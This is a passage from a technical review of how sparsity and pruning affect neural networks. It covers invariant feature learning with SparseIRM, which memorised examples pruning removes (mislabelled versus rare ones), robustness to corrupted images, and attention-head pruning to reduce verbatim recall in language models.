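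Zhou and colleagues object that dense training may already have discarded the invariant features the mask is supposed to find. In the example with 305 features, training could end with zero weight on all five invariant features because the other 300 fit all the training data. Pruning by weight size would then remove those five, and retraining would continue without them. SparseIRM applies the sparsity constraint from the first training step, so it never starts from a dense solution.

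### Results on coloured digits and objects

Zhou and colleagues trained fully connected networks of different widths on 50,000 Colored MNIST images. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The three versions of IRM all use the IRMv1 penalty.

| Training | Width 64 | Width 160 | Width 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.9 | 20.2 | 22.6 |
| Ordinary, with sparsity | 15.0 | 20.2 | 23.5 |
| IRM | 59.8 | 68.5 | 60.2 |
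| IRM, pruned afterwards (MRM) | 62.0 | 68.3 | 69.3 |
| SparseIRM | 63.5 | 70.0 | 73.6 |
| Ordinary, without the spurious colour | 72.6 | 72.9 | 74.5 |

At width 640, sparsity alone raised the accuracy of ordinary training by only 0.9 percentage points, leaving it far below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. The IRM penalty alone raised accuracy by 37.6 points, and adding sparsity to IRM gained another 13.4. This matches the simplified example. If a model may use only one feature, ordinary training picks colour because it has the lower training error, and the IRM penalty is needed to make colour the worse choice.

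Size alone also did no harm. The network trained without the spurious colour, at the same widths and with equally noisy labels, improved slightly as width increased. IRM got worse beyond width 160, and much worse with less data. With 20,000 images and a width of 640, IRM scored 36.8 per cent, MRM 53.6 and SparseIRM 68.5.

The results for the much larger ResNet-18 were similar. One dataset put objects from eight classes on coloured backgrounds, and the other joined each CIFAR-10 photograph to a handwritten digit that predicted the label in training.

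| Training | Coloured backgrounds | Photographs with digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.6 | 39.5 |
| Ordinary, with sparsity | 54.4 | 40.1 |
| IRM | 72.5 | 51.3 |
| IRM, pruned afterwards (MRM) | 58.4 | 56.7 |
| SparseIRM | 87.4 | 63.9 |
| Ordinary, without the spurious feature | 87.9 | 83.7 |

On the coloured backgrounds, pruning after training made IRM 14 points worse, while SparseIRM nearly matched the network that never saw a spurious background. SparseIRM was still 20 points short on the joined images. With REx, which penalises differences in error between environments, the methods ranked in the same order on the joined images, but the sparse version's lead over the unpruned version on the coloured backgrounds shrank from 15 points to 6.5.

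#### Whether the colour is gone

A network might keep information about colour without using it. To check, Zhou and colleagues trained a small second network to predict colour from the features learned by the networks of width 640, on images where colour was unrelated to the label. It was right on 89 per cent of test images with features from IRM, 83 per cent with those from MRM and 50 per cent with those from SparseIRM. Guessing between two colours would also give 50 per cent, so SparseIRM had removed the colour from its features. The MRM network scored 69 per cent on the main task while keeping most of the colour information, so a network did not have to remove colour completely to do fairly well.

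#### How tight the limit was

Zhou and colleagues attribute these gains to the sparse network being too small to hold all the spurious and irrelevant features. That explanation does not fit the network sizes and scores well. Their published algorithm keeps half of the roughly 661,000 weights in the network of width 640, which leaves about 330,000, or between six and seven per training image. A construction by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues lets a two-layer network fit any labels on 50,000 images of this size with only about 100,000 weights. The dense network of width 64 has only about 29,000 weights, less than a tenth as many as the sparse one, but it scored 59.8 per cent with IRM, while the sparse network scored 73.6.

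SparseIRM's results may also come from the way its mask is trained. All the probabilities start at 1, so with the limit K set to half the weights, the first projection lowers them to about 0.5. The temperature τ starts at 1, so the smooth mask then multiplies each weight by a random number distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. This disturbs the network early in training, much as dropout does. Zhou and colleagues did not compare SparseIRM with IRM plus dropout, or with a fixed random mask of the same size, so their experiments do not separate the effect of the limit from that of the disturbance.

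A third possibility is that the sparse network did not fit the noise, much as pruned networks leave wrong labels unfitted. Training accuracy gives this some support. In a ten-class version of the task with 20 per cent label noise, IRM at width 640 scored 89.8 per cent in training and 57.5 per cent in the test. SparseIRM scored 69.5 per cent in the test and 79.2 per cent in training, close to the roughly 80 per cent that a network could reach in training by using only shape and memorising nothing. But IRM's extra ten points in training may come from using colour as well as from memorising labels.

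### The corrected theorem

Zhou and colleagues also offered a proof for the linear model. Suppose that K equals the number of invariant features. Their theorem says that if each environment has more than

Q₁ + Q₂ ln(d/δ)

examples, where d is the total number of features and Q₁ and Q₂ do not depend on d, then with probability at least 1 − δ the invariant features have a lower IRM objective than any other set of at most K features.

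The idea behind the constraint is sound, because a model with five features cannot avoid the penalty by fitting 200 noisy labels exactly. If the set contains a spurious feature, the best coefficients differ between environments and the penalty is positive. If it contains an irrelevant feature in place of an invariant one, the model predicts the label less well. There are about 21 billion ways to choose five features out of 305, but the data needed grow only with the natural logarithm of that number, which is about 24, compared with 211 for all 2³⁰⁵ possible subsets. The same logarithmic dependence protects the LASSO from irrelevant inputs.

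*Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity* (Du and Banerjee, 2025) identifies a mistake in the proof. The proof has to show that the error measured on the training examples is close to the true error for every candidate set of features. According to Du and Banerjee, the original argument confuses the two kinds of error. It relies on an equation that does not hold for arbitrary sets of features in a finite sample, and it leaves out a term that appears when a set cannot express the true rule, which is true of nearly every wrong set. The claimed rate at which the gap between the two errors shrinks is therefore wrong. With the term put back, the number of examples required also depends on the total number of features in a way missing from the original theorem.

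Du and Banerjee repaired the result by changing the model of the data. In the original, every spurious feature follows the label equally strongly, so the total size of the inputs grows with the number of such features. Their version lets the strengths vary and limits their overall size. Like the original proof, theirs replaces IRMv1's squared gradient with the penalty

ρ Σₑ [Rₑ(v) − min Rₑ(vₑ)],

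which measures how much lower the error in each environment would be with a classifier vₑ fitted to that environment alone. With E environments and k invariant features, their theorem says that the invariant features win against every other set of at most k features, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of examples per environment is at least of the order of

(a polynomial in k) × log(E·d/δ).

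The logarithmic dependence therefore still holds, under somewhat different assumptions. The spurious features must still vary between environments, and the more they vary, the fewer examples the theorem requires. Du and Banerjee add that in this model ordinary training, with or without a sparsity constraint, cannot recover the invariant features even with unlimited data.

#### Sparse weights and selected features

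The theorem is about the number of features, but SparseIRM constrains the number of weights. Du and Banerjee point out that SparseIRM does not select features. It masks weights inside the extractor, but the extractor's outputs need not be sparse, and the last layer uses all of them.

In Colored MNIST, each image has a red channel and a green channel, and the digit appears in one while the other is zero. Let r and g be the values of the same pixel in the two channels. A hidden unit that computes r + g responds to ink of either colour, so it helps recognise shapes. A unit that computes r − g is positive for red ink and negative for green, so it detects colour. Both units use two weights. Deleting either weight makes the unit respond to only one colour, so its output still carries colour information. To ignore colour, the network has to make the two weights equal. Limiting the number of non-zero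 weights does not encourage this, so the gradients of the IRM penalty have to make them equal.

Du and Banerjee's own method applies the limit to the last layer. After each gradient step, it keeps the s largest coefficients and zeroes the rest, which avoids searching all possible sets. They prove that this comes close to the best invariant classifier, again with a logarithmic dependence on the number of features. The proof assumes that each feature reaching the last layer is purely invariant, purely spurious or purely irrelevant. If earlier layers mix shape and colour in one feature, the last layer cannot keep one and drop the other.

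One test used ResNet-18 on photographs joined to digits, and each sparse method set 12 per cent of the weights to zero. Ordinary training scored 44.9 per cent without sparsity and 44.8 per cent with it, so sparsity alone again made almost no difference. IRM scored 52.9 per cent, IRM with ProbMask 57.3, and IRM with a sparse last layer 62.4. On ten-colour digits with a smaller network, ProbMask scored slightly higher than the sparse last layer, at 65.2 per cent against 63.0.

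Such light pruning is far from the theorem's setting, where K is the number of invariant features. The ten-colour digit experiment also counts against the idea that the mask works by preventing the network from fitting noise. The network with ProbMask reached 92.2 per cent training accuracy, compared with 70.8 for plain IRM and 73.1 for a network trained without colour, yet it beat plain IRM by six points in the test.

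### When the spurious feature is the simple one

A tighter limit may do harm, because spurious features are often simpler than the real pattern. Arjovsky and colleagues raise this in an imagined dialogue between two students at the end of their paper. They argue that training tends to find a low-capacity solution among all the exact fits, and that a large patch of green is easier to detect than a cow. In their example, the label is a million times its cause, and an effect of the label is at least a million times the label. Predicting the label from the cause takes coefficients of around a million, but predicting it from the effect takes coefficients of a millionth or less. Any penalty on the size of the weights therefore strongly favours using the effect, which is spurious.

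That example is about the size of weights, but limiting their number causes the same problem. A few central pixels are enough to tell a red digit from a green one, but telling a 4 from a 5 takes many more. A network allowed very few weights could detect only colour.

A strong IRM penalty rules out using colour, however few parameters that takes, but the sparsity limit must still leave enough parameters for the invariant rule. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example of too little capacity, in which the label is x² and x is normally distributed around zero with a variance that differs between environments. The only invariant rule a linear model can express is to predict zero every time, even though x determines the label completely. They conclude that invariance is more likely to be achieved in high-capacity models. This is in tension with the case for SparseIRM, which needs a network small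 enough to exclude noise but large enough to represent the real pattern.

A recent theorem helps to separate the cases where sparsity works from those where it does not. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, consider rules that use at most k of n features. With enough training examples, roughly

(D + k log n)/ε,

where D is the capacity of rules on any k features, every such rule that fits the training data has an error of at most ε, with high probability. This remains true under changed conditions, provided the features used by the learned rule and the true rule keep the same joint distribution. All other features can change arbitrarily.

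In one example, the top-left pixel is red in every training photograph of a cat or dog. A network could learn to tell cats from dogs but swap its answers whenever that pixel is yellow. It would fit the training data perfectly and misclassify photographs with a yellow pixel there. A preference for sparse rules excludes this rule, because the pixel adds a feature without improving the fit. In Colored MNIST, however, colour does improve the fit, and using it instead of shape raises training accuracy from 75 to 85 per cent. The sparsest accurate rule uses colour, so the theorem offers no protection when the relation between colour and label changes in the test data.

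Under other assumptions, a limit can remove spurious features without IRM. *Pruning Spurious Subgraphs for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) studies graphs in which one part determines the label and the rest is spurious. Its method combines ordinary training with a limit on the number of edges. The paper proves that a suitable limit removes only spurious edges, under an assumption about the data. This limit applies to edges in the input, each of which belongs to one part or the other, rather than to weights, which can serve both.

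### Tests on real photographs

In all of SparseIRM's tests, the experimenters built the spurious feature. They made it a strong predictor in training, varied its strength between labelled environments, and then reversed its relationship to the label at test time. Ordinary training is bound to fail under those conditions, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. Spurious features in real data may be weaker, more numerous and harder to name, and their relationship to the label may not reverse.

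Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026), in *Domain-Aware Pruning*, tested a related idea on five collections of real images, each divided into environments such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, or cameras in different places. They trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way, froze its weights and learned only a mask. For each weight they compared the direction of the gradient in every pair of training environments:

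S = −(average over pairs of sign(gₐ)·sign(g_b)).

A weight scores −1 if all environments would change it in the same direction. With three environments, it scores 1/3 if one would change it in the opposite direction from the other two. The mask tends to remove weights with high scores, on the assumption that they serve features specific to one environment. The table gives accuracy in environments left out of training. PACS contains pictures in four styles, and TerraIncognita contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras.

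| Weights removed | PACS | TerraIncognita | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 54.2 | 65.7 |
| 20% | 85.8 | 53.2 | 65.9 |
| 40% | 87.8 | 51.1 | 65.9 |
| 60% | 87.2 | 48.2 | 63.8 |
| 80% | 86.0 | 46.4 | 62.2 |

Pruning's best average gain is 0.2 percentage points, whereas SparseIRM gained 13 points over IRM on coloured digits. Pruning helped on PACS but hurt at every sparsity level on TerraIncognita. The sparse networks were all saved during a single run that targeted 99.9 per cent sparsity, so a run targeting 40 per cent might do somewhat better.

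IRM averaged 62.5 per cent on the same five collections, three points below ordinary training. Sazdar and colleagues took the IRM figure from an older study but trained the ordinary network themselves, so part of the difference may come from the training set-up. Even so, IRM's penalty gave no visible benefit on real photographs, though it had added nearly 38 points on coloured digits.

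## Which memorised examples pruning removes: mislabelled ones and rare ones

The pruned networks that Jin and colleagues trained did not fit most of the wrong labels. A network can only memorise a truck labelled "frog", but it also has to memorise a correctly labelled truck of a kind that appears once in the training set. If pruning removes both kinds of example, it protects against noise but makes the network worse on rare cases.

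### Where classifiers store wrong labels

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, looked for where image networks store wrong labels. They gave 10 per cent of the training images a random wrong label and trained each network until it fitted nearly all of them.

They looked at whole layers first. They reset one layer of a trained ResNet-9 to its starting weights, froze the others, and retrained that layer on only the correctly labelled images. For most layers, the network still gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels. The frozen layers must therefore have held enough information to reproduce the wrong labels, so resetting or pruning any one of these layers would not have removed the memorised labels.

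They then looked at neurons, counting each channel in a convolutional layer as one neuron. For 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, they switched off neurons one at a time until the prediction changed. At each step they chose the neuron that mattered most to that image and least to a random batch of others. The prediction changed after an average of 5.1 neurons for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. These neurons were scattered over many layers.

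This seems to support the idea that pruning can remove noise, but the search worked on one known image at a time. CIFAR-10 had 5,000 wrong labels, so removing five neurons for each would take 25,000 removals unless the same neurons are involved in many images. A low count may also mean only that the prediction was easy to change, not that those five neurons stored the label.

Ordinary sparsity methods did not identify these neurons. A ResNet-9 that kept 40 per cent of its weights fitted 99.8 per cent of the wrong labels, as expected in the light phase of sparse double descent.

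However, Maini and colleagues were able to train a network to keep what it memorises in separate neurons, using a method called example-tied dropout. Some neurons in each layer are always active, and each training image also activates a small set of its own. After training, they delete the image-specific neurons. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the deletion.

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Correct labels | Test images |
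|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3 → 3.1 | 99.9 → 90.8 | 79.3 → 82.7 |
| MNIST | 100 → 0.1 | 100 → 99.2 | 99.0 → 99.3 |
| SVHN | 99.6 → 1.4 | 99.9 → 95.8 | 89.5 → 89.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the deletion removed about 4,800 wrong labels and about 4,100 labels that the experimenters had not changed. Maini and colleagues found that most of the images in the second group were ambiguous, wrongly labelled in the original dataset, or unlike anything else in it. The method separates what many images share from what is specific to one image, so it can also remove a correct label when the image is unusual.

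### Critical and non-critical weights

In *Robust early-learning* (2021), Xia and colleagues report that only some weights, which they call critical, matter for fitting correct labels, while the rest tend to fit wrong ones. They sort the weights into these two groups again at every training step. As Wei and colleagues describe the method, critical weights get the usual gradient update and the others get only weight decay.

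Xia et al. sort weights into critical and non-critical by the product of each weight and its gradient. A weight of 0.5 scores 0.1 if its gradient is 0.2 but only 0.005 if its gradient is 0.01, so it is more likely to count as non-critical in the second case. He et al. used nearly the same score as a pruning rule, and test accuracy still dipped at moderate sparsity. But Xia et al. apply the score from early in training, and a weight they shrink at one step can become critical at the next.

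The timing of a gradient-based pruning score matters because a gradient reflects what the network is learning at that moment. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that a two-layer convolutional network, trained on examples that each combine a class signal with noise, first uses the signal to fit all the correctly labelled examples without fitting the wrong labels. Later, the gradient towards the noise becomes larger than the gradient towards the signal, and the network memorises the wrong labels. A gradient-based score computed then would favour the weights used for memorising. Consistent with this, Maini and colleagues found that, when a tenth of the labels were wrong, those examples contributed about as much to the size of the gradient as all the correctly labelled examples together, and in nearly the opposite direction.

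In the theorem, every correctly labelled example shares a signal with the rest of its class, but a rare example may not. If its useful features occur in only one training image, they contribute about as little to the early gradient as a wrong label does, and a pruning rule that protects the weights behind shared patterns would probably not protect the weights behind those features.

*Tackling Noisy Labels with Network Parameter Additive Decomposition* (2024) splits every weight into a sum of two parts instead of sorting weights into groups. It trains one part to absorb the effect of mislabelled data and uses the other to make predictions. This is closer than sorting to what Liu and Lu found in networks trained on clock arithmetic, where each weight combined a rule part and a noise part.

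### Feldman's argument for memorising rare cases

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learner sometimes must memorise to reach the lowest possible test error. In this argument, each class is a mixture of subtypes, such as bird species photographed from different angles. The mixture is "long-tailed", meaning that a few subtypes are common and many are rare. The learner has no advance information about how common each subtype is, and it cannot predict the label of some subtypes without an example.

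Suppose a model is trained on 10,000 photographs. The "bird" class contains common subtypes, 1,000 rare subtypes that each make up one photograph in 10,000, and 40,000 oddities that each make up one in a million. Suppose also that the model gets a rare subtype or an oddity wrong unless it has memorised an example of it.

- Of the 1,000 rare subtypes, about 368 appear exactly once in the training set. Memorising those photographs makes the model right on 368 × 1/10,000, or 3.68 per cent, of future photographs.
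- Of the 40,000 oddities, about 396 appear exactly once. Memorising those gains 396 × 1/1,000,000, or 0.04 per cent.

Nearly all the benefit comes from the first group, but the learner can't tell the groups apart, because each of the 764 photographs resembles nothing else. It can therefore only memorise all of them or none. Memorising all of them gains 3.72 percentage points, and the useless half adds almost nothing to test error, so memorising everything is the better choice.

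Feldman's theorem turns this into a price for each one-off example that a learner fails to fit. The price is the expected frequency of the subtype, given that it appeared exactly once,

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹],

where α is a subtype's frequency and n is the number of examples. In the bird example, τ₁ is about 0.49/n. Feldman's own example has 50,000 examples and 50,000 subtypes, with the i-th most common having a frequency proportional to 1/i. The price there is about 0.47/n, and about 17 per cent of the examples are one-offs. With ten classes, a learner that does not memorise them ends up about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable error, which is about 15 per cent.

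The same reasoning applies to some wrong labels. If a one-off example's label is more likely to be right than any other, the learner should memorise it, and the extra error from not memorising it is multiplied by the margin between that label's probability and the next most likely label's. With two classes and one label in ten wrong, the margin is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. But when a mislabelled example belongs to a subtype with many other examples, the learner can infer the right label from those, and memorising the wrong one can do harm.

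This fits the large gains from pruning at high noise. The wrong labels in Jin and colleagues' data were random, so most fell on ordinary pictures with many correctly labelled neighbours. Feldman thinks that errors in benchmark datasets are few and mostly fall on unusual examples, where the case for ignoring them is much weaker.

The theory rests on an idealised model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, questions how far such settings apply to typical datasets. It also leaves open what happens when rare features occur together. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising each one separately can help in that case.

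#### A test on real images

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) measured memorisation by training 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70 per cent of the images. For each image, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. For about 32 per cent of the training images, training on the image raised a network's chance of classifying it correctly by at least 30 percentage points.

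Removing all of these memorised images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing equally many random ones lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised images were therefore slightly more useful than random ones, even though they included mislabelled images. Feldman and Zhang looked through the most memorised images and found a mixture of unusual pictures and labelling errors.

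They also found 1,641 pairs in which one memorised training image clearly raised accuracy on one test image. The pairs involved 1,462 test images, or 2.9 per cent of the test set, and 1,298 of those each depended on a single training image. In most pairs the two images looked alike, as the theory predicts. If pruning makes a network forget the training image, the network is likely to become less accurate on the matching test image.

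### Images that suffer when overall accuracy hardly changes

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for the predictions that pruning changes. They trained 30 dense networks and 30 pruned networks at each of four sparsities, pruning by removing the smallest weights during training. They called a test image a pruning identified exemplar, or PIE, if the most common prediction among the dense networks differed from the most common among the pruned ones. They also tested whether each class's accuracy had changed by more or less than overall accuracy.

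The table gives their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet's 50,000 test images. The last row is for networks that kept all their weights but stored them less precisely, in 16 bits instead of 32.

| Weights removed | Accuracy (%) | Classes affected | PIEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68 | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |
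| None, 16-bit storage | 76.65 | 58 | 2,019 |

At 50 per cent sparsity, overall accuracy had dropped by only 0.8 points, but accuracy on 170 classes had changed by significantly more or less than the average. Fewer classes had losses than gains, but the losses were larger.

Chance could explain much of the counts at low sparsity. The test's threshold was 5 per cent, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would pass even if pruning had no effect. Storing weights in 16 bits hardly changes a network, yet it produced 58 affected classes and more PIEs than removing 30 per cent of the weights. Many of these images are probably borderline cases whose predictions change between any two sets of training runs. The effect of pruning is clear only from about 50 per cent sparsity for classes and 70 per cent for single images.

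PIEs are difficult for dense networks too. A dense ResNet-50 classified about 40 per cent of them correctly, compared with 77 per cent of all test images. To find out why, Hooker and colleagues had 85 people examine 1,230 images without telling them which were PIEs.

| Property of the image | PIEs (%) | Other images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong or not determined by the picture | 20.1 | 8.9 |
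| Several objects | 59.2 | 39.5 |
| Class very similar to another class | 43.6 | 8.9 |
| Blurred, framed, black and white or otherwise degraded | 13.7 | 14.4 |
| Drawing, sculpture or other abstract form | 5.8 | 3.4 |

Wrong and inadequate labels were more than twice as common among PIEs, the images whose predictions changed with pruning, as among other images, but about four-fifths of PIEs had adequate labels. The two groups differed more in how often they required fine distinctions, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab. Because these were test images, the study shows which predictions changed, not which training labels the networks forgot. The results are consistent with the long-tail theory but don't test it directly.

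*Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) links the harm more closely to rarity, using medical images. Across several datasets, architectures and pruning methods, accuracy generally fell earlier and further for rare diseases than for common ones, although some individual diseases did not follow the trend. The paper's explanation is that a network builds many overlapping features for a common disease and can lose some of them, but builds few for a rare one.

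### Corrupted and shifted images

Capacity that seems unnecessary on ordinary test images can also matter when conditions change. In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) measured how many weights they could remove before test error rose by more than half a percentage point. They repeated the measurement on images corrupted by noise, blur, weather effects and similar changes. The first three networks in the table were trained on CIFAR-10 and the last on ImageNet.

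| Network | Removable weights, ordinary images (%) | Removable weights, corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 84.9 | 66.7 |
| VGG16 | 98.0 | 80.9 |
| WRN16-8 | 98.0 | 95.7 |
| ResNet18 | 85.8 | 63.6 |

These figures are averages over many corruptions. For some kinds of random noise, the figure for ResNet20 fell almost to zero, even though people could still recognise the pictures easily. VGG16 and WRN16-8 (a wide residual network) looked equally prunable on ordinary images but differed greatly on corrupted ones, so an ordinary test set would not have shown which was safer to prune.

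Hooker and colleagues found the same weakness on ImageNet. At 90 per cent sparsity, accuracy fell by 40 per cent relative to the dense network on images with one kind of noise, and by 8 per cent on brightened images. Pruning can therefore make a network less sensitive to noise in its training labels while making it more sensitive to noise in the images it later classifies.

Liebenwein and colleagues avoided much of this loss by adding some of the corruptions to the training images. ResNet20 could then again lose about 85 per cent of its weights with little drop in accuracy on either ordinary or corrupted images. The sparse network therefore had enough weights to handle corruption but had not learned to. The corruptions kept for testing were similar in type to those used in training, so the remedy may not extend to unanticipated changes. Liebenwein and colleagues advise against pruning at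 all when such changes are likely.

### Whether the harm comes from pruning itself

Jin and colleagues argue that earlier work on how pruning harms some examples more than others is incomplete. They say pruning hurts particular groups of examples only at relatively high sparsity, and that the cause is the network's smaller size rather than pruning itself. As evidence, they report that their best pruned networks fit every group of clean examples well, and that pruning and narrowing a network affect overlapping sets of examples.

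The ImageNet counts support the first point, since removing 30 per cent of the weights had little more effect than storing all the weights in 16 bits. But Jin and colleagues averaged over groups of 2,500 images on CIFAR-10, and a group can improve on average while a rare subtype within it gets worse. They also measured the fit to training images after longer training than usual, whereas Hooker and colleagues measured predictions on new images. The level of sparsity at which pruning does harm also varies. It was lower for rare diseases in the medical study, and almost any pruning did harm on some corrupted images.

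If size is the cause, a small dense network trained from the start loses the same accuracy, even if nobody compares it with a larger one. Feldman's theorem implies this, because it shows that any limit on memorisation can reduce accuracy. For example, training methods that protect privacy prevent a network from memorising individual labels. Feldman cites a case in which a model reached 82.7 per cent accuracy on house numbers with private training and 92.8 per cent without it. Private training also adds random noise during learning, so the limit on memorisation may not explain the whole gap.

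### Whether a pruning rule can tell a wrong label from a rare case

If an example is the only one of its kind in the training data, no rule that uses only that data can determine whether it is mislabelled or rare. Pruning rules use weights, activations and gradients, which all come from the same images and labels, so they cannot add the missing information about how common the subtype is.

A rare example is easier to tell from a mislabelled one when the data contain a few others like it. Suppose one label in ten is wrong, with the errors spread evenly over nine other classes. The chance that three photographs of the same rare bird all carry the same wrong label is 0.1³/81, or about one in 80,000, so three matching labels are good evidence that the label is right. To use this evidence, a pruning rule would have to keep weights that help fit only three images while deleting weights that help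 fit only one.

Recent rules are not designed to do that. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Label-Noise Resistant Learning via Optimal Brain Damage Masking*, return to Le Cun and colleagues' method of 1990 and apply it to the connections in a network's last layer, through which the error signal from every wrong label passes. A connection with weight w adds a = vw to the score of a class, where v is the value of the feature. They show that removing it raises the estimated training error by at most

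(average of a²)/8,

because the curvature contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is a predicted probability, and this is never more than 1/4. During training, their method therefore tends to mask the connections with the smallest root-mean-square value of a.

They report better accuracy than earlier methods on datasets with wrong labels, but the score favours masking connections that matter only for rare examples. A connection that adds 3 on one image in 1,000, and nothing on the others, has a root-mean-square value of 3/√1000, or about 0.09. One that adds 0.2 on every image has a value of 0.2. The score does not use labels, so the method would mask the first connection sooner whether or not that one image is labelled correctly, even though the connection may decide how the image is classified.

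Their second theorem does not separate the two cases either. According to the theorem, masking lowers an upper limit on the gradient error from wrong labels. That limit is proportional to the overall size of the last layer's remaining weights, so masking any non-zero weight lowers it, even one chosen at random.

Other researchers try to distinguish between examples rather than between weights. In *Late Stopping*, Yuan, Feng and Liu (2023) note that the usual practice of trusting examples with a low error discards correctly labelled but difficult ones, which a network needs to reach its best accuracy. Their method aims to keep these by training for longer and gradually removing the examples most likely to be mislabelled. Maini and colleagues suggest flagging an image as mislabelled if switching off a few neurons changes its prediction. The number of neurons that had to be switched off correctly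 ranked a random mislabelled image against a random correctly labelled one 89 per cent of the time. This is an easier task than separating wrong labels from rare cases, because most correctly labelled images are ordinary.

A person can often supply knowledge that the training data lack. For example, someone who knows birds can recognise a rare species from one photograph. Hooker and colleagues suggest using PIEs to choose which images people should check. If training images selected this way resembled the PIEs in their study, deleting them all without checking would discard about four adequately labelled images for every badly labelled one.

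## Pruning and verbatim recall in language and image models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, and some models can complete long passages of their training text word for word. A model recalls a training passage verbatim if it produces the next k tokens exactly when given the first k. The usual test uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

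Unlike a wrong label, a memorised passage is usually correct text, so recalling it need not make predictions on new text worse. People object to recall mainly because the text may be private or under copyright. Recall also requires a run of correct tokens, while a label is a single answer. If a model has an independent 99 per cent chance of getting each token right, it reproduces a 32-token passage exactly about 72 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per token the figure is 19 per cent, and at 90 per cent it is 3 per cent. A small disturbance to the model can therefore stop most verbatim recall while the model still gets nearly every token right.

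A model can complete a list of the months without having seen that particular list, so not all recall is memorisation in Feldman's sense. In *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) make memorisation easier to distinguish from other recall by planting altered sequences in the training data, which a model is unlikely to reproduce unless it has trained on them.

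Even so, much recalled text must take up space in the weights. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) estimates that GPT-Neo 6B, which can output nearly a gigabyte of its training data, uses about 10 per cent of its capacity to store verbatim text. If the argument for sparsity applies here, pruning should remove these passages before it damages the model's general language ability.

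### Switching off attention heads

Each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, has several attention heads. At each position, a head assigns weights to the tokens up to that point and passes on a weighted average of information about them. Earlier work had found that many heads contribute little to benchmark scores. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, tested whether removing such heads reduces recall.

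They froze the model's weights and multiplied each head's output by a gate. The gate is 1 if σ(α) exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, where σ is the logistic function and α is a learned number for that head. Training the gates minimises

max(0, L_gated − L_original − ln r) + λΣσ(α),

where L is the average prediction loss on a benchmark. With r = 1, their setting, the first term is zero as long as the gated model predicts at least as well as the original. The second term is an L1 penalty on the smoothed gates. The memorised passages play no part in this objective.

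The table shows results for k = 32, with gates trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

| Model and heads removed | WikiText perplexity | Passages recalled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL, none of 1,200 | 10.08 | 5,540 |
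| GPT-2-XL, 729 chosen by gates | 9.16 | 473 |
| GPT-2-XL, 729 at random | 146.82 | 330 |
| Pythia 2.8B, none of 1,024 | 7.56 | 20,000 |
| Pythia 2.8B, 396 chosen by gates | 7.32 | 2,875 |
| Pythia 2.8B, 396 at random | 18.30 | 4,326 |
| Pythia 6.9B, none of 1,024 | 6.90 | 20,000 |
| Pythia 6.9B, 374 chosen by gates | 6.73 | 3,500 |
| Pythia 6.9B, 374 at random | 17.20 | 4,751 |

In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights, the gates cut recall by 91.5 per cent and slightly improved perplexity. In the two Pythia models, with 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights, recall fell by more than 80 per cent, again with slightly better perplexity. The counts cover only passages that the full model recalled, so they could not rise and would miss any passages that only the pruned model could complete.

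#### What the random control shows

Removing 729 heads at random reduced the number of passages GPT-2-XL recalled even more than the gates did, but it also ruined the model's predictions of ordinary text. A model that damaged will also fail to recite passages, so a low recall count means little unless the model can still predict ordinary text well.

The experiment does not show that the heads unnecessary for a benchmark are the ones that store passages, because removing random heads in the control also eliminated more than three-quarters of the recall in both Pythia models. The gates eliminated more in both models at k = 32, but at k = 50 they left 4,770 passages in Pythia 2.8B, while random removal left 4,661. Recall seems to depend mainly on how many heads remain, and the choice of heads seems to matter mainly for perplexity. Jin and colleagues had similar results with wrong labels, where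 deleting random weights often worked as well as deleting the smallest.

Results from a second set of gates fit this reading. These gates were trained on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. In Pythia 2.8B, they switched off only 249 heads and left 6,995 passages, close to the 7,326 left by random removal. Accuracy was 75.4 per cent with the gates and 36.2 per cent with random removal. One of the GPT-2-XL controls is doubtful, however, because the paper lists identical recall counts for 729 and 558 randomly removed heads at all three prompt lengths, which looks like a copying error.

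#### The choice of benchmark

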